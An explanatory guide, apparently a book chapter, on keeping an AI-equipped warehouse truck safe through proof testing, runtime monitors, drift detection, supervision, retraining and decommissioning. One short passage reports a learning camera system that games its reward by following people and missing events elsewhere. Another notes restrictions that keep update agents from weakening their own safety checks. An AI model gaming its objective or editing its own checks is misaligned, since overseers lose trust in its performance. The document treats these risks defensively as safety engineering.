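### Proof tests

A proof test is a periodic test for failures that self-diagnosis does not detect. The truck has a backup relay that cuts power to the drive motor if the normal stop command has no effect. The truck needs this relay less than once a year, so the contacts could weld together without anyone noticing. In this example, such undetected dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about once in 570 years.

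Immediately after a successful test, the probability that the relay has failed is practically zero. It then rises steadily and reaches the failure rate times the test interval just before the next test. The average is half of that:

average probability of failure ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

A year has 8,760 hours, all of which count because contacts can corrode while the truck is parked. With a yearly test, the result is:

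2 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁴

If the site skips one annual proof test, the test interval doubles, and the average probability of failure on demand also doubles, to about 1.8 × 10⁻³. This moves the figure from the SIL 3 band to the SIL 2 band on the scale for rarely used functions.

A poor test can be as bad as a skipped one. If a technician presses the stop button and the truck stops, the normal brakes alone may have stopped it, which could hide a failed relay. If the yearly test reveals only 90 per cent of the relay's failures and the rest stay hidden until the site replaces the relay after ten years, the relay's average probability of failure on demand is about 1.7 × 10⁻³.

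Technicians can also leave a fault behind. If they forget to remove a bypass after one test in 1,000, and it stays there until the next test, the relay is out of action for 0.1 per cent of the time. That is more downtime than its own failures cause. Monthly tests wouldn't reduce the downtime from forgotten bypasses, because each mistake would last a twelfth as long but there would be twelve times as many chances to make it.

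The laser scanner needs testing far more often than the relay because it has to act about eight times a year, whenever the camera misses someone. If the scanner failed without warning, the camera would next miss someone about six weeks later on average, probably long before a yearly test would reveal the fault.

The formula also applies to a knocked camera. If one knock every two years goes unreported and the site checks the angle every month, the camera is out of position about 2 per cent of the time. Painting a target beside the charger for the truck to measure every day would reduce this to about 0.07 per cent.

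### Why the formula does not describe a model's wrong outputs

The formula describes a part, such as a relay, that works after each test, breaks at a random moment and stays broken until the next test. Testing the relay twice as often halves its average probability of failure, because technicians find and repair failures sooner. More frequent testing does not change the miss probability of a network that cannot recognise a crouching picker, because the network has had that weakness since the site installed it.

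The stored-picture test for hardware faults provides no new information about how well the network detects people, because an unchanged network should give the same answers for the same pictures every year. To measure how well it detects people, the site needs new pictures with human-checked labels.

The measured miss probability also holds only for inputs like those in the tests, and a constant failure rate can't describe how the inputs change. They might stay similar for three years and then change in a single morning when people switch to winter clothes.

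### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor is a program that checks, while the machine is working, whether to trust the network's output. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to illustrate three situations that a monitor might have to detect. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but may appear in too few training images. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of the settings its developers chose for training.

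*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a small network that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. The unfamiliar-input monitor measured four properties of each picture, such as brightness and the amount of edge detail, and rejected pictures with values that would be extreme among the training images. The model-error monitor rejected pictures if values computed near the network's output were unlike those that had led to correct detections.

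The network failed to meet a strict standard for locating the runway on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 test images. The first two columns of results below were calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Errors caught | All images rejected | Correct images rejected, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19.1% | 15.0% |
| Model error | 20% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
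| All three | 48% | 40.8% | 31.1% |

The three monitors together did only slightly better than chance, since rejecting 41 per cent of the images at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. The model-error monitor did much better relative to chance, catching 20 per cent of the errors while rejecting 11 per cent of the images. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors with so many false alarms are not ready for safety-critical systems.

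They also blurred the test images as if the camera were behind frosted glass. At medium strength, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images, nearly twice as many as before. The unfamiliar-input monitor still rejected only about 19 per cent of images and caught less than a sixth of the errors. A dirty lens could have a similar effect, so this kind of monitor cannot replace cleaning. Even mild electronic noise caused the same monitor to reject almost every image, although the network was right on about two-thirds of them.

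A monitor trained to predict missed people can do better than general methods for detecting unfamiliar input. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor based on comparing a detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose vision model, and trained on examples where the detector had missed someone. Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in a standard set of photographs. In the images the monitor accepted, it found 84.5 per cent, with the monitor set to reject about 5 per cent of the images in which the detector had found everyone. With three general methods for detecting unfamiliar input, the corresponding figures were only 65.1 to 65.5 per cent.

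In rain, snow and fog, the figure rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. On new kinds of images, Zimmermann and colleagues' results average 34.2 per cent, although they conclude that the method achieves about 85 per cent there too. Most of those images were cartoons, sketches, tattoos and the like, which matter little in a warehouse. It matters more that the detector still missed 15.5 per cent of the people in accepted photographs. The monitor also needs a second large network, which could delay the truck's reaction.

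Another approach is to have a monitor check the detector's output against simple rules. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, required a simulated car to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. The detector broke this requirement in 31 of 100 difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of the 31. In one run, low sun hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor reacted because someone it had been tracking had vanished. In both runs it missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

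The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent, which for the truck would mean a needless alarm every 14 operating hours. The detection rate overstates the monitor's performance, because they counted failures using the same requirement that the monitor checks. If the network never detects a crouching picker, there is no track to lose, so the monitor raises no alarm and the failure is not counted.

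ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) notes that an alarm is useful only if the machine can still reach a safe state. The truck needs 2.33 metres to stop from full speed, so an alarm raised when a picker is one metre away comes too late. On the evidence so far, the designers could use a monitor to slow the truck when the picture looks unfamiliar, but they shouldn't count the monitor as a replacement for the laser scanner.

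### Detecting drift without constant false alarms

Drift is a change over time in the inputs or surroundings that makes the model's test results unrepresentative. Monitoring software usually looks for it by comparing recent data with a reference set. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common detection methods once a day for 30 simulated days on census data that had not drifted. The widely used population stability index raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 samples. With 200 samples a day, it raised one on an average of 1.6 of the 30 days.

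The index divides the data into ten ranges and compares the share in each with the reference. Even if the data haven't changed, the index averages roughly 9 divided by the number of samples. With 50 samples, that is 0.18, just below the usual alarm level of 0.2. Singh's data had 14 columns, and each could exceed that level by chance. One truck records about 32 crossings per working day, so a daily check on that truck alone would raise an alarm almost every day.

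Another method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 on average and detected the strongest drift on up to 90 per cent of days. Singh reports that a stricter threshold substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show identical counts with and without it. These rates are a reason for caution about small samples, but they don't predict how the methods would perform on the truck, because camera images are much more complex than census data.

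Repeatedly checking for drift creates false alarms. *What Changed?* (2026) reports that two well-known drift detectors raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried. It recommends a test that works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. In the paper's experiment, this test had a false-alarm rate of 0.00 but took 20 per cent longer to detect a change.

#### Counting the scanner's stops

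The truck's owner can count how often the scanner stops the truck after the camera has missed someone, which avoids having to compare images. One truck works 4,000 hours a year and records 8,000 crossings. If the camera misses one person in 1,000 and the scanner catches nearly all of them, the log will contain about 8 such stops a year.

| | One truck | Twenty trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings per year | 8,000 | 160,000 |
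| Expected stops per year at a miss probability of 10⁻³ | 8 | 160 |
| Expected stops per year if the miss probability doubles | 16 | 320 |
| Time for the doubling to show | About a year | About 18 days |

The times in the last row come from a simple betting test. The score starts at 1 and doubles with every stop of this kind. It also shrinks continuously as the trucks work:

score = 2^(number of stops) × e^(−8 × truck-years)

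The owner investigates when the score reaches 20. If the miss probability has not changed and the stops are independent, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often someone checks. If the miss probability has doubled, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 16 × ln 2 − 8, or about 3.1, per truck-year. At that rate, it reaches ln 20, about 3.0, in just under a year with one truck and in about 18 days with 20 trucks.

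A fixed threshold would be simpler but less reliable. The owner could investigate whenever the fleet has at least 14 stops in an 18-day period, when 8 are expected. Each period would have about a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one over the 20 periods in a year would be about 50 per cent.

After a long quiet period, the betting test's score is so low that a later change takes longer to show, so the owner needs a version of the test that restarts. Combining the results from 20 trucks helps only if the change affects all of them. If one truck has a scratched lens and misses twice as many people, the fleet's yearly total rises from 160 misses to 168, which nobody would notice. The owner therefore also has to compare the trucks with each other.

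Someone also has to review the footage, because the scanner stops the truck for pallets as well as people. The log should include every crossing, or the owner could mistake a busy month for a decline in the camera's performance. Crossings that both sensors miss will not appear as stops, so pickers need an easy way to report that a truck came too close.

This count gives a much earlier warning than injuries would, because twenty trucks at the tolerable rate would seriously injure someone only about once every 12.5 years.

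#### Acting on an alarm

Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan before deployment how they will respond to monitoring alerts, including what to do immediately, how to assess the impact and how to correct the cause. For the truck, the immediate action could be to halve its speed to 1 m/s, which reduces the stopping distance from 2.33 to 0.83 metres. Staff can then clean the lens, check the camera angle and look for features shared by the people the system missed.

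Drift does not necessarily mean that the model needs retraining. In the experiments in *What Changed?*, conventional detectors reacted to harmless input changes as if the model had become worse. IET adds that an attacker may have caused the drift, in which case retraining on the new data could do what the attacker wants.

### What an operator can realistically supervise

A supervisor cannot stop the truck in time to protect a picker who steps out just in front of it. If the supervisor takes three seconds to notice the danger, understand it and press stop, the truck travels 6 metres before the brakes act. A supervisor can more realistically be expected to help stopped trucks, watch for unusual patterns and take the fleet out of service.

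Requests for help can overload a single supervisor. In a hypothetical control room, one supervisor looks after 20 trucks and spends an average of 1.5 minutes on each request. At one request per truck per hour, the supervisor is busy half the time. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a truck waits about 1.5 minutes on average. At 1.8 requests per truck per hour, the average wait rises to 13.5 minutes. If a power cut stops all 20 trucks at once, the last one waits nearly half an hour.

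In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but some sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests formed a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

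Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. It responded to the outage by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks, so the company needs evidence that the cars' own decisions are good enough.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio is hard to judge without knowing how often the vehicles need help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered questions from US senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often their remote staff intervene. Network delays and staff qualifications varied between companies. Markey's office argues that vehicles without a driver need much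 stricter safeguards for remote assistance than those with a human backup on board, which is sensible because nobody in a driverless vehicle can correct a late or mistaken answer.

#### Inattention and over-trust

Supervisors find long quiet periods as difficult as queues. Experiments on radar watchkeeping in the 1940s found that people miss more rare signals after about half an hour. The Tempe operator, who was streaming a television show when the test car hit a pedestrian, is an extreme example of this common weakness.

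Frequent false alarms make it worse. If a monitor like Yang and Wang's raised false alarms on 3.6 per cent of the fleet's 160,000 yearly crossings, staff would get about 5,800 false alarms a year. The cameras would miss about 160 people in that time, so even if the monitor caught nearly all of those misses, only about one alarm in 40 would be genuine. Staff would soon learn to dismiss the alarms without looking, and nearly all of those dismissals would be correct by the usual standards of their job.

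IET asks designers to give people enough time to understand the situation, and to write warnings that require little knowledge of how the AI works. For example, "Camera 3 blocked: truck stopped in aisle 7" is better than "Input anomaly score 0.94". IET also warns that noise, heat, fatigue or illness can distract users, so they may respond more slowly on a night shift than they did when tested in a quiet office.

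Pickers can also trust the truck too much. The owner can measure this by recording how far ahead of the truck people cross. If the typical distance falls from 6 metres to 3 over a year, the owner should reassess the assumption that only one failure to stop in 100 causes a serious injury.

### Why cutting power is not always safe

Stopped robotaxis in San Francisco blocked traffic and sometimes each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to move certain cars first to free the rest, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stationary cars could block emergency services after an earthquake or during a fire.

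Stopping a warehouse truck or cutting its power can cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. If the truck stops in front of a fire exit, people may be unable to get out. If it has trapped someone against a rack, cutting the power may lock the brakes and keep the person trapped. On a ramp, a truck whose brakes need power to hold could roll away, so designers often use springs that apply the brakes when the power fails. Cutting power to the computer as well could erase the last seconds of the log and switch off the warning lights.

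Yang and Wang distinguish three responses to an alarm. A fail-safe system moves to a condition with minimal risk, often by stopping. A fail-operational system switches to a backup and keeps working. A degraded system continues with restrictions, such as a lower speed. The truck may need all of these in different places. If its camera fails in an open aisle, the truck can stop, but in front of an exit it could move clear at 0.3 m/s using the laser scanner, provided the scanner still works. At that speed, it needs only about 18 centimetres to stop.

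Before the truck enters service, the designers have to choose how it will respond to losing permission to act in each place and task. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends withdrawing a robot's permission at random moments and comparing what it does with the approved plan. The random timing makes this a good test because people tend to plan for stops at the beginning or end of a task, and it is easy to forget a stop in the middle, such as halfway through lifting a pallet.

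### Who may restart the truck

The right person to restart a truck depends on why it stopped. A site could use these rules:

| Reason for the stop | Who may restart it | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detected someone, who then left | The truck itself | Camera and scanner both report a clear path for several seconds |
| Scanner detected someone the camera missed | A trained person beside the truck | The person checks the path, and the truck saves the recording |
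| Unfamiliar picture | Supervisor, at low speed | A second view shows that the path is clear |
| Someone pressed the emergency stop | A trained person beside the truck | The person finds out why, checks the area and resets the button |
| Collision, hardware fault or failed proof test | Maintenance technician | Repair and a new stop test |

Resetting an emergency stop should only allow a restart, and the restart itself should require a separate command. Otherwise, a truck could start moving while the person who reset it is still standing in front of it.

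Remote restarts need stricter limits because the supervisor may be looking through the same dirty lens that caused the problem. A ceiling camera can give a second view, but racks may still hide someone on the floor. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, and that it had never used this outside training. A similar speed limit would suit the truck, with the scanner active throughout.

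The site should be strictest after a stop in which the scanner detected someone the camera had missed. The network reported an empty aisle while the picker was there and will report the same whether or not the picker has moved, so someone has to walk over and look.

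## Changing, retraining and retiring the system

Changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20 per cent of the incidents in HSE's sample, and people have more reasons to change a system that contains a learned model. The manufacturer retrains the network to detect more people, a supplier issues a security fix, and the warehouse moves a rack. The truck may run smoothly after each change and still be less safe than its test results suggest, because those results come from before the truck or the building changed.

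### What each change invalidates

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assessing robots, lists changes that can undo a safety claim without any obvious failure. They include recalibrated sensors, different loads, new kinds of user and updates to cloud services. This table applies the idea to the invented truck:

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | Where the work restarts |
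|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Miss rates, tests of the converted file, and the share of the camera's misses that the scanner catches | Realisation (stage 10) |
| New camera | Image preparation, calibration and reaction time | Detailed system requirements (stage 9) |
| Moved rack | Crossings per hour, and the places where people step out unseen | Hazard and risk analysis (stage 3) |
| Speed raised from 2 to 2.5 m/s | Stopping distance, which grows from 2.33 to 3.33 metres, and the chance of serious injury | Hazard and risk analysis (stage 3) |
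| Temporary staff in December | The assumption that one failure to stop in 100 causes serious injury | Hazard and risk analysis (stage 3) |
| Software patch | Reaction time, library versions and possibly the network's output | Realisation (stage 10) |

The moved rack is the easiest change to overlook, because nobody touches the truck.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, recommends recording which checks engineers ran against which component versions. When a version changes, a rule marks every check that depends on it as stale. If the camera's firmware goes from 4.1 to 4.2, each check run with 4.1 stays stale until someone repeats it or explains why it still applies. The same rule could cover the rack if the site gave its floor plan a version number.

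### From request to rollback

ISO/IEC TR 5469 expects planning for changes to start during development. ISO/IEC suggest a model change protocol, which lists the foreseeable reasons for a change and what to do in each case. For the truck, one such reason would be an alarm from the count of people whom the scanner caught and the camera missed. The procedure could then run as follows:

1. Someone requests the change in writing and gives the reason and the exact versions involved.
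2. Engineers carry out an impact analysis, which is an assessment, before the change, of what it could do to safety.
3. They return to the earliest lifecycle stage that the change affects and redo the work from there.
4. They run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find out whether the change has broken something that used to work.
5. Someone who did not make the change approves or rejects it.
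6. The site installs the new version on a few trucks first.
7. If trouble appears, the site rolls back to the previous version.

The impact analysis has to cover more than the part that changes. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a paper on updating robot skills, refers to the problem of undeclared consumers, which are programs that use a component's output without its developers knowing. Suppose the warehouse's fleet computer uses the person counts from the trucks to choose quiet routes. If a retrained network reports fewer people in one aisle, the computer could send the whole fleet there.

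*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes targeted regression tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation of the system for changes to a robot's body, physical authority or core behaviour, or to people's exposure to hazards. Retraining is hard to treat as a minor change, even if its purpose is narrow, because images added for one hazard can change how the network responds to others. A team that adds images of kick scooters should therefore also repeat the tests with crouching pickers.

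A staged release can find gross faults, but not a moderate loss of performance. Two trucks record about 1,300 crossings in a month. If the new network misses one person in 1,000, the scanner will probably catch one or two of those misses. If the network misses two in 1,000, the expected number is between two and three, which is too small a difference to detect. A network that missed one person in 100 would stand out, with about 13 misses. The comparison that decides whether to release the model therefore has to come before the staged release. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* makes this comparison on held-out test episodes, whereas online services often compare versions on live traffic.

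Rolling back is also a change, and it can produce an untested combination, such as the old network with a camera that a technician has fitted since the last release. IET recommends configuration control over hardware, data, third-party libraries and AI tools as well as the team's own software, so that the team can restore a combination it has tested. The truck should be parked during any update or rollback, and it should not start if the installation fails halfway.

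### A retrained model that is better on average

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the truck's network and runs the old and new versions on the same 100,000 recorded crossings.

| | Crossings | Old model misses | New model misses | Old miss rate | New miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90,000 | 80 | 30 | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| Dusk | 10,000 | 20 | 40 | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| Total | 100,000 | 100 | 70 | 0.10% | 0.07% |

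Total misses fall by 30 per cent, but the miss rate at dusk doubles. If the scanner catches 95 per cent of the people the camera misses, the average rate of serious injury falls from 1 to 0.7 per million operating hours, so the new model meets the target. During dusk hours, the rate rises from 2 to 4, so the new model would put pickers on the late shift at greater risk while mostly benefiting the day shift.

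The average also depends on when the truck works. If more than about 22 per cent of crossings happen at dusk, the new model misses more people overall than the old one. A site with a long evening shift could exceed that share in winter.

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The totals in the table don't show how many there are. At dusk, there must be at least 20, because the new model misses 40 people and the old one missed only 20. Across all crossings, there could be from 20 to 70. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates that have the same overall accuracy, although one causes one negative flip in ten answers and the other causes three.

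The dusk result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur in only about one in 70 tests, even if they missed entirely different people.

The team also can't easily replace the tests by predicting the flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in language models answering multiple-choice and mathematics questions, and found none that worked universally. Training methods can reduce the number of flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) preserves the margin by which an image classifier favours correct answers for classes it has already learned. According to the paper, this can make the classifier learn new classes less well, so the method adds a second training signal to compensate.

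The team also needs new evidence about the laser scanner. The earlier tests measured how often the scanner caught people whom the old network missed, and the new network misses different people. If the team recorded the scanner during the same crossings and it caught all 70, that would again support a catch rate of 95 per cent. The 40 catches at dusk alone would support only about 93 per cent.

The manufacturer could reject the new model, collect more pictures taken at dusk and try again. It could also use the new model in daylight and the old one at dusk, which would reduce the misses to 50. That would require a light sensor and switching software, which would become part of the safety-related system. Releasing the new model everywhere because 70 misses are fewer than 100 would be the worst choice for the late shift. A better acceptance rule would set a limit for each condition in the hazard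 analysis before anyone sees the results.

### Learning during operation

A network could also adjust its own parameters while the truck is working. ISO/IEC classify uses of AI by their effect on safety. Their example classification allows such learning only at usage level D, where the AI is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one because the designers have kept them separate. At all other levels, the model may learn only during development.

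The main reason is that test results describe the model as it was when engineers tested it. As the model keeps learning, its behaviour moves away from what they tested and may depart from its specification. ISO/IEC also warn that continued learning can overemphasise common data at the expense of rare but critical conditions. For example, the truck might detect 7,992 people correctly in a year and miss 8. If it learns from its own output, it has thousands of examples that confirm its present behaviour, and it records the 8 misses as empty aisles.

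A learning system may also find a way to score well without doing its job. ISO/IEC describe a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people, so it follows them around and may miss critical events elsewhere.

Level D excludes some AI that is not part of a safety function. A route planner that learns which aisles are fastest has no role in stopping the truck, but it could learn to prefer an aisle full of pickers, where the truck would have to make more safety stops. ISO/IEC place AI that changes how often a safety function has to act at level C, where the report's table does not allow learning in service. A program that learns when to order new pallets would be a safer candidate for level D. The report's text is less strict than its table and calls only for very careful consideration before anyone uses self-changing systems at the higher levels.

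Advocates of continuous learning argue that a frozen model becomes outdated as its surroundings change, and they propose limits on what learning can alter. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) calculates a region of parameter values where a model still meets a stated requirement, such as a level of performance on earlier tasks. If an update would leave the region, the method moves it back inside. The guarantee is probabilistic and covers only that requirement. The method could prevent the truck from getting worse at recognising people like those in its old recordings, but it couldn't show that the truck recognises people in a new style of black jacket.

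*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* focuses on who may change the safety checks. It describes one system whose coding agents cannot modify the safety and verification services, and another whose updating program is not allowed to weaken its own acceptance rule. Both restrictions make sense for any retraining process, including one that people run.

The case for letting the truck learn on board is weak. If 20 trucks each learn separately, the site has 20 different networks and can no longer combine their records. Each truck would need nearly three and a half years of clean operation to support the target, and its network would keep changing during that time. The manufacturer can instead collect recordings from the whole fleet, have people label them, retrain offline and release one tested version. This is slower, but the fleet misses about 160 people a year, too few for hourly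 learning to help much.

### Three ways to manage frequent updates

| Approach | What happens before each update | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full reassessment | The team repeats the validation and an assessor reviews it | Too slow for frequent updates |
| Changes approved in advance | The manufacturer follows a plan that the regulator has already approved | Covers only changes that someone foresaw |
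| Safety case updated from live data | The team compares versions, then checks each claim against operating data | Live data arrive after people have been exposed |

Full reassessment gives the clearest result, but 20 trucks running day and night need about two months to record 59,900 crossings. A manufacturer that retrained every month would never finish assessing one network before training the next. Replaying old recordings through the new network takes far less time, but the recordings gradually become a less reliable test if developers keep choosing the model that does best on them.

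Factories also have practical reasons to keep updates infrequent. *Embedding the MLOps Lifecycle into OT Reference Models* (Schindler, Binder and colleagues, 2025) points out that many industrial systems run around the clock and can't tolerate unplanned downtime. Gradual updates and tests in live production, which are common for online software, suit these systems poorly. The paper recommends isolated test environments and proposes updating models during existing maintenance phases.

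#### Changes approved in advance

The best-developed example of advance approval comes from medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, explains the system in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

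- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests address those risks

A change needs no new application if it is in the approved plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol. A plan can cover changes that software makes automatically. If the manufacturer breaks the plan, FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek a court order. In the webinar FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained that plans are optional and that each belongs to one authorised version of a device.

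Relatively few manufacturers used the system at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted plans for 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent). More than half of the 28 were in radiology.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve that was made under a plan. Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans to help diagnose a form of lung scarring. Version 2 added a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead. The research team, which includes staff of the software's maker, ran both versions on data from the same 300 patients.

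| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The versions disagreed on 10 patients. From the published figures, version 2 must have corrected eight of version 1's errors and introduced two new ones. The improvement is encouraging but small, and the comparison reused the patients from the original approval study. Both versions found only 11.8 per cent of cases in patients whose lungs still worked normally.

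The plan required the team to show that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. That margin might be tolerable for a tool that supports doctors, who have other evidence. For the truck, it would allow the camera's miss rate to rise from 0.1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. A plan for the truck would need far tighter limits for each lighting condition and posture, and far more than 300 test cases. Each new version should be compared with the originally approved one, since a series of small permitted losses could otherwise add up.

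#### Safety cases updated from live data

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a pattern for safety cases that change with the system. The pattern combines controls on updates and rollback, comparisons between versions, and performance indicators with alert thresholds. Each piece of evidence carries a date and a link to earlier versions. In the truck's safety case, the claim that the camera misses no more than one person in 1,000 could depend on the running count of scanner stops. If the count triggered an alarm, the software would mark the claim as unsupported.

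Such a link can get a claim withdrawn sooner than a yearly review would, but it can't replace tests before release. Even with 20 trucks, a doubling of the miss rate takes about 18 days to detect, and people cross in front of the trucks during that time.

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, defines compliance as the distance between a robot's current state and the region of states that its certification covers. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can measure this distance as a single number, so the operator has to monitor several substitutes. If a confirmed failure leads to recertification, the new test scenarios have to include that failure, which is a good rule for any system.

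Their treatment of gradual changes in the surroundings is less convincing. They restrict what the robot may do if it degrades, but if the surroundings slowly drift away from the certified conditions, they call for recertification or a revised operational design domain (ODD) instead. A truck whose camera image has become too dark is dangerous whether the fault lies in the camera or the aisle's lamps, so it should slow down while recertification takes place.

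Pre-approved changes currently have stronger support, with a legal basis and at least one published comparison of versions. A manufacturer could also combine the approaches by retraining under an approved plan, using live data to decide when to retrain, and reserving full reassessment for a new camera or a higher speed.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

A warehouse that changes its own truck can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, imposes these duties on anyone who makes a substantial modification in the course of their work. The modification can be physical or digital. It counts as substantial if all of the following are true:

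- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It therefore requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

If the warehouse raised the top speed to 2.5 m/s and had to connect a longer-range scanner to the stop circuit, it would probably become the manufacturer of the modified truck. Its duties would then include a new risk assessment, technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

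Retraining is harder to classify. If the warehouse retrains the network and doubles the miss rate at dusk, it has increased a risk by digital means. Whether the change is substantial then depends on whether the extra risk requires a new protective device. If the warehouse installs nothing, it could argue that no device was necessary, but an inspector could disagree. The warehouse should get the manufacturer's written agreement before it retrains anything. It keeps its duties as an employer even if the change is not substantial.

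The definition excludes changes that the manufacturer planned, so manufacturers have a reason to describe future retraining in their original documents. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in the initial assessment.

### Security patches that cannot wait

A security flaw may let an attacker disable the truck's person detector, so the site's managers want to install the patch today. The patch may also slow the truck's computer, so the safety engineer wants to test it for weeks. Both concerns are justified. If the patch adds 0.1 seconds to the reaction time, the stopping distance at full speed grows from 2.33 to 2.53 metres.

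Designers can avoid much of this conflict by running the software that communicates with the outside world on a separate computer from the safety functions. The site can then patch that software without changing the code that stops the truck, as long as tests have shown that the separation works.

If the flaw is in the safety computer itself, the site can reduce the danger while the tests run. It can disconnect the truck from the network, if the truck can work without it. It can also install the patch and limit the truck to 1 m/s. At that speed, the truck stops within 0.93 metres even with the extra delay, well under the original 2.33 metres.

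The manufacturer should have a short set of tests ready for urgent patches. In these tests, it could measure the reaction time, compare the network's outputs on the probe images, and carry out several stops with the camera and the scanner separately. A team could finish these in a day and complete the remaining regression tests before restoring full speed. If the patch fails, rolling it back restores the security flaw, so the truck has to stay disconnected or parked.

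Some defences against attack change the model as well as the software around it. For example, developers can train a network on deliberately manipulated pictures to make it harder to fool. ISO/IEC warn that the properties that protect a system against attacks can conflict with those required for functional safety. A team should therefore treat such a defence as retraining and test it fully.

### Taking the truck out of service

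ISO/IEC match decommissioning to the disposal process in the AI lifecycle standard but give no advice on what to do with a model or its data.

A truck that no longer works can still injure someone. Its battery holds energy, a raised load can fall, and the truck may roll down a ramp if a technician releases the spring brakes to tow it. Site staff should lower the load, secure the wheels and isolate the battery before anyone removes parts.

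Pickers who have spent three years stepping in front of a truck that stops for them may keep doing so after it is replaced by a forklift that doesn't detect people. If the warehouse replaces its trucks gradually, workers may not know which vehicles detect people. The site should add new markings and brief workers before replacing the first truck. It also has to check whether anything else depended on the old trucks, such as a fleet computer that used their person counts.

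Stored footage of employees raises privacy questions, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* lists consent, retention and access among the matters that designers of learning robots have to settle. But investigators may need the logs if someone reports an injury later, other sites may still use the same model, and recordings of people the camera missed are especially useful for testing the next truck. The owner should decide before the first recording what to keep, for how long and who may see it. The owner should also cancel the old truck's passwords and network certificates so that nobody can use its computer to connect to the site.

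Reusing the model elsewhere amounts to starting a new project, even if the network file is identical, because the existing evidence covers only one type of truck in one warehouse. If a manufacturer copies the software to a smaller vehicle with its camera 1.2 metres above the floor and leaves the height setting at 2 metres, the software will estimate that a person 8 metres away is 13.3 metres away. The new team can reuse the training records and the list of known weaknesses, but it has to do its own hazard analysis, find out how often people cross the vehicle's path, and validate the complete system again.
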